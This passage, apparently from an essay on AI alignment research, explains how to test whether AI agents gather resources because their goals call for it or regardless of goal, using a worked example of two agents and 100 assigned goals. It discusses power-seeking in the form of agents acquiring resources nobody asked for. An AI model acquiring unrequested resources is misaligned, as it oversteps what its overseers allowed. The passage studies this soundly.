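The agent would then need to repeat this with other goals, including some that gathering would hinder. Suppose researchers assign 100 goals and find that gathering is the best first move for 70 of them. An agent that gathers for 65 of those 70 and two of the other 30 is choosing means that suit its goals. A second agent that gathers for 65 of the 70 and 28 of the 30 is gathering almost regardless of the goal. If the researchers counted only how often each agent gathers, the second would look like better evidence for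 convergence, with 93 cases against 67.

The figure of 70 depends on which goals the researchers listed, so this test wouldn't show what goals training produces. To study that, researchers could train many systems on different rewards, put each in a situation unlike its training, and count how many gather resources that nobody asked them to gather.
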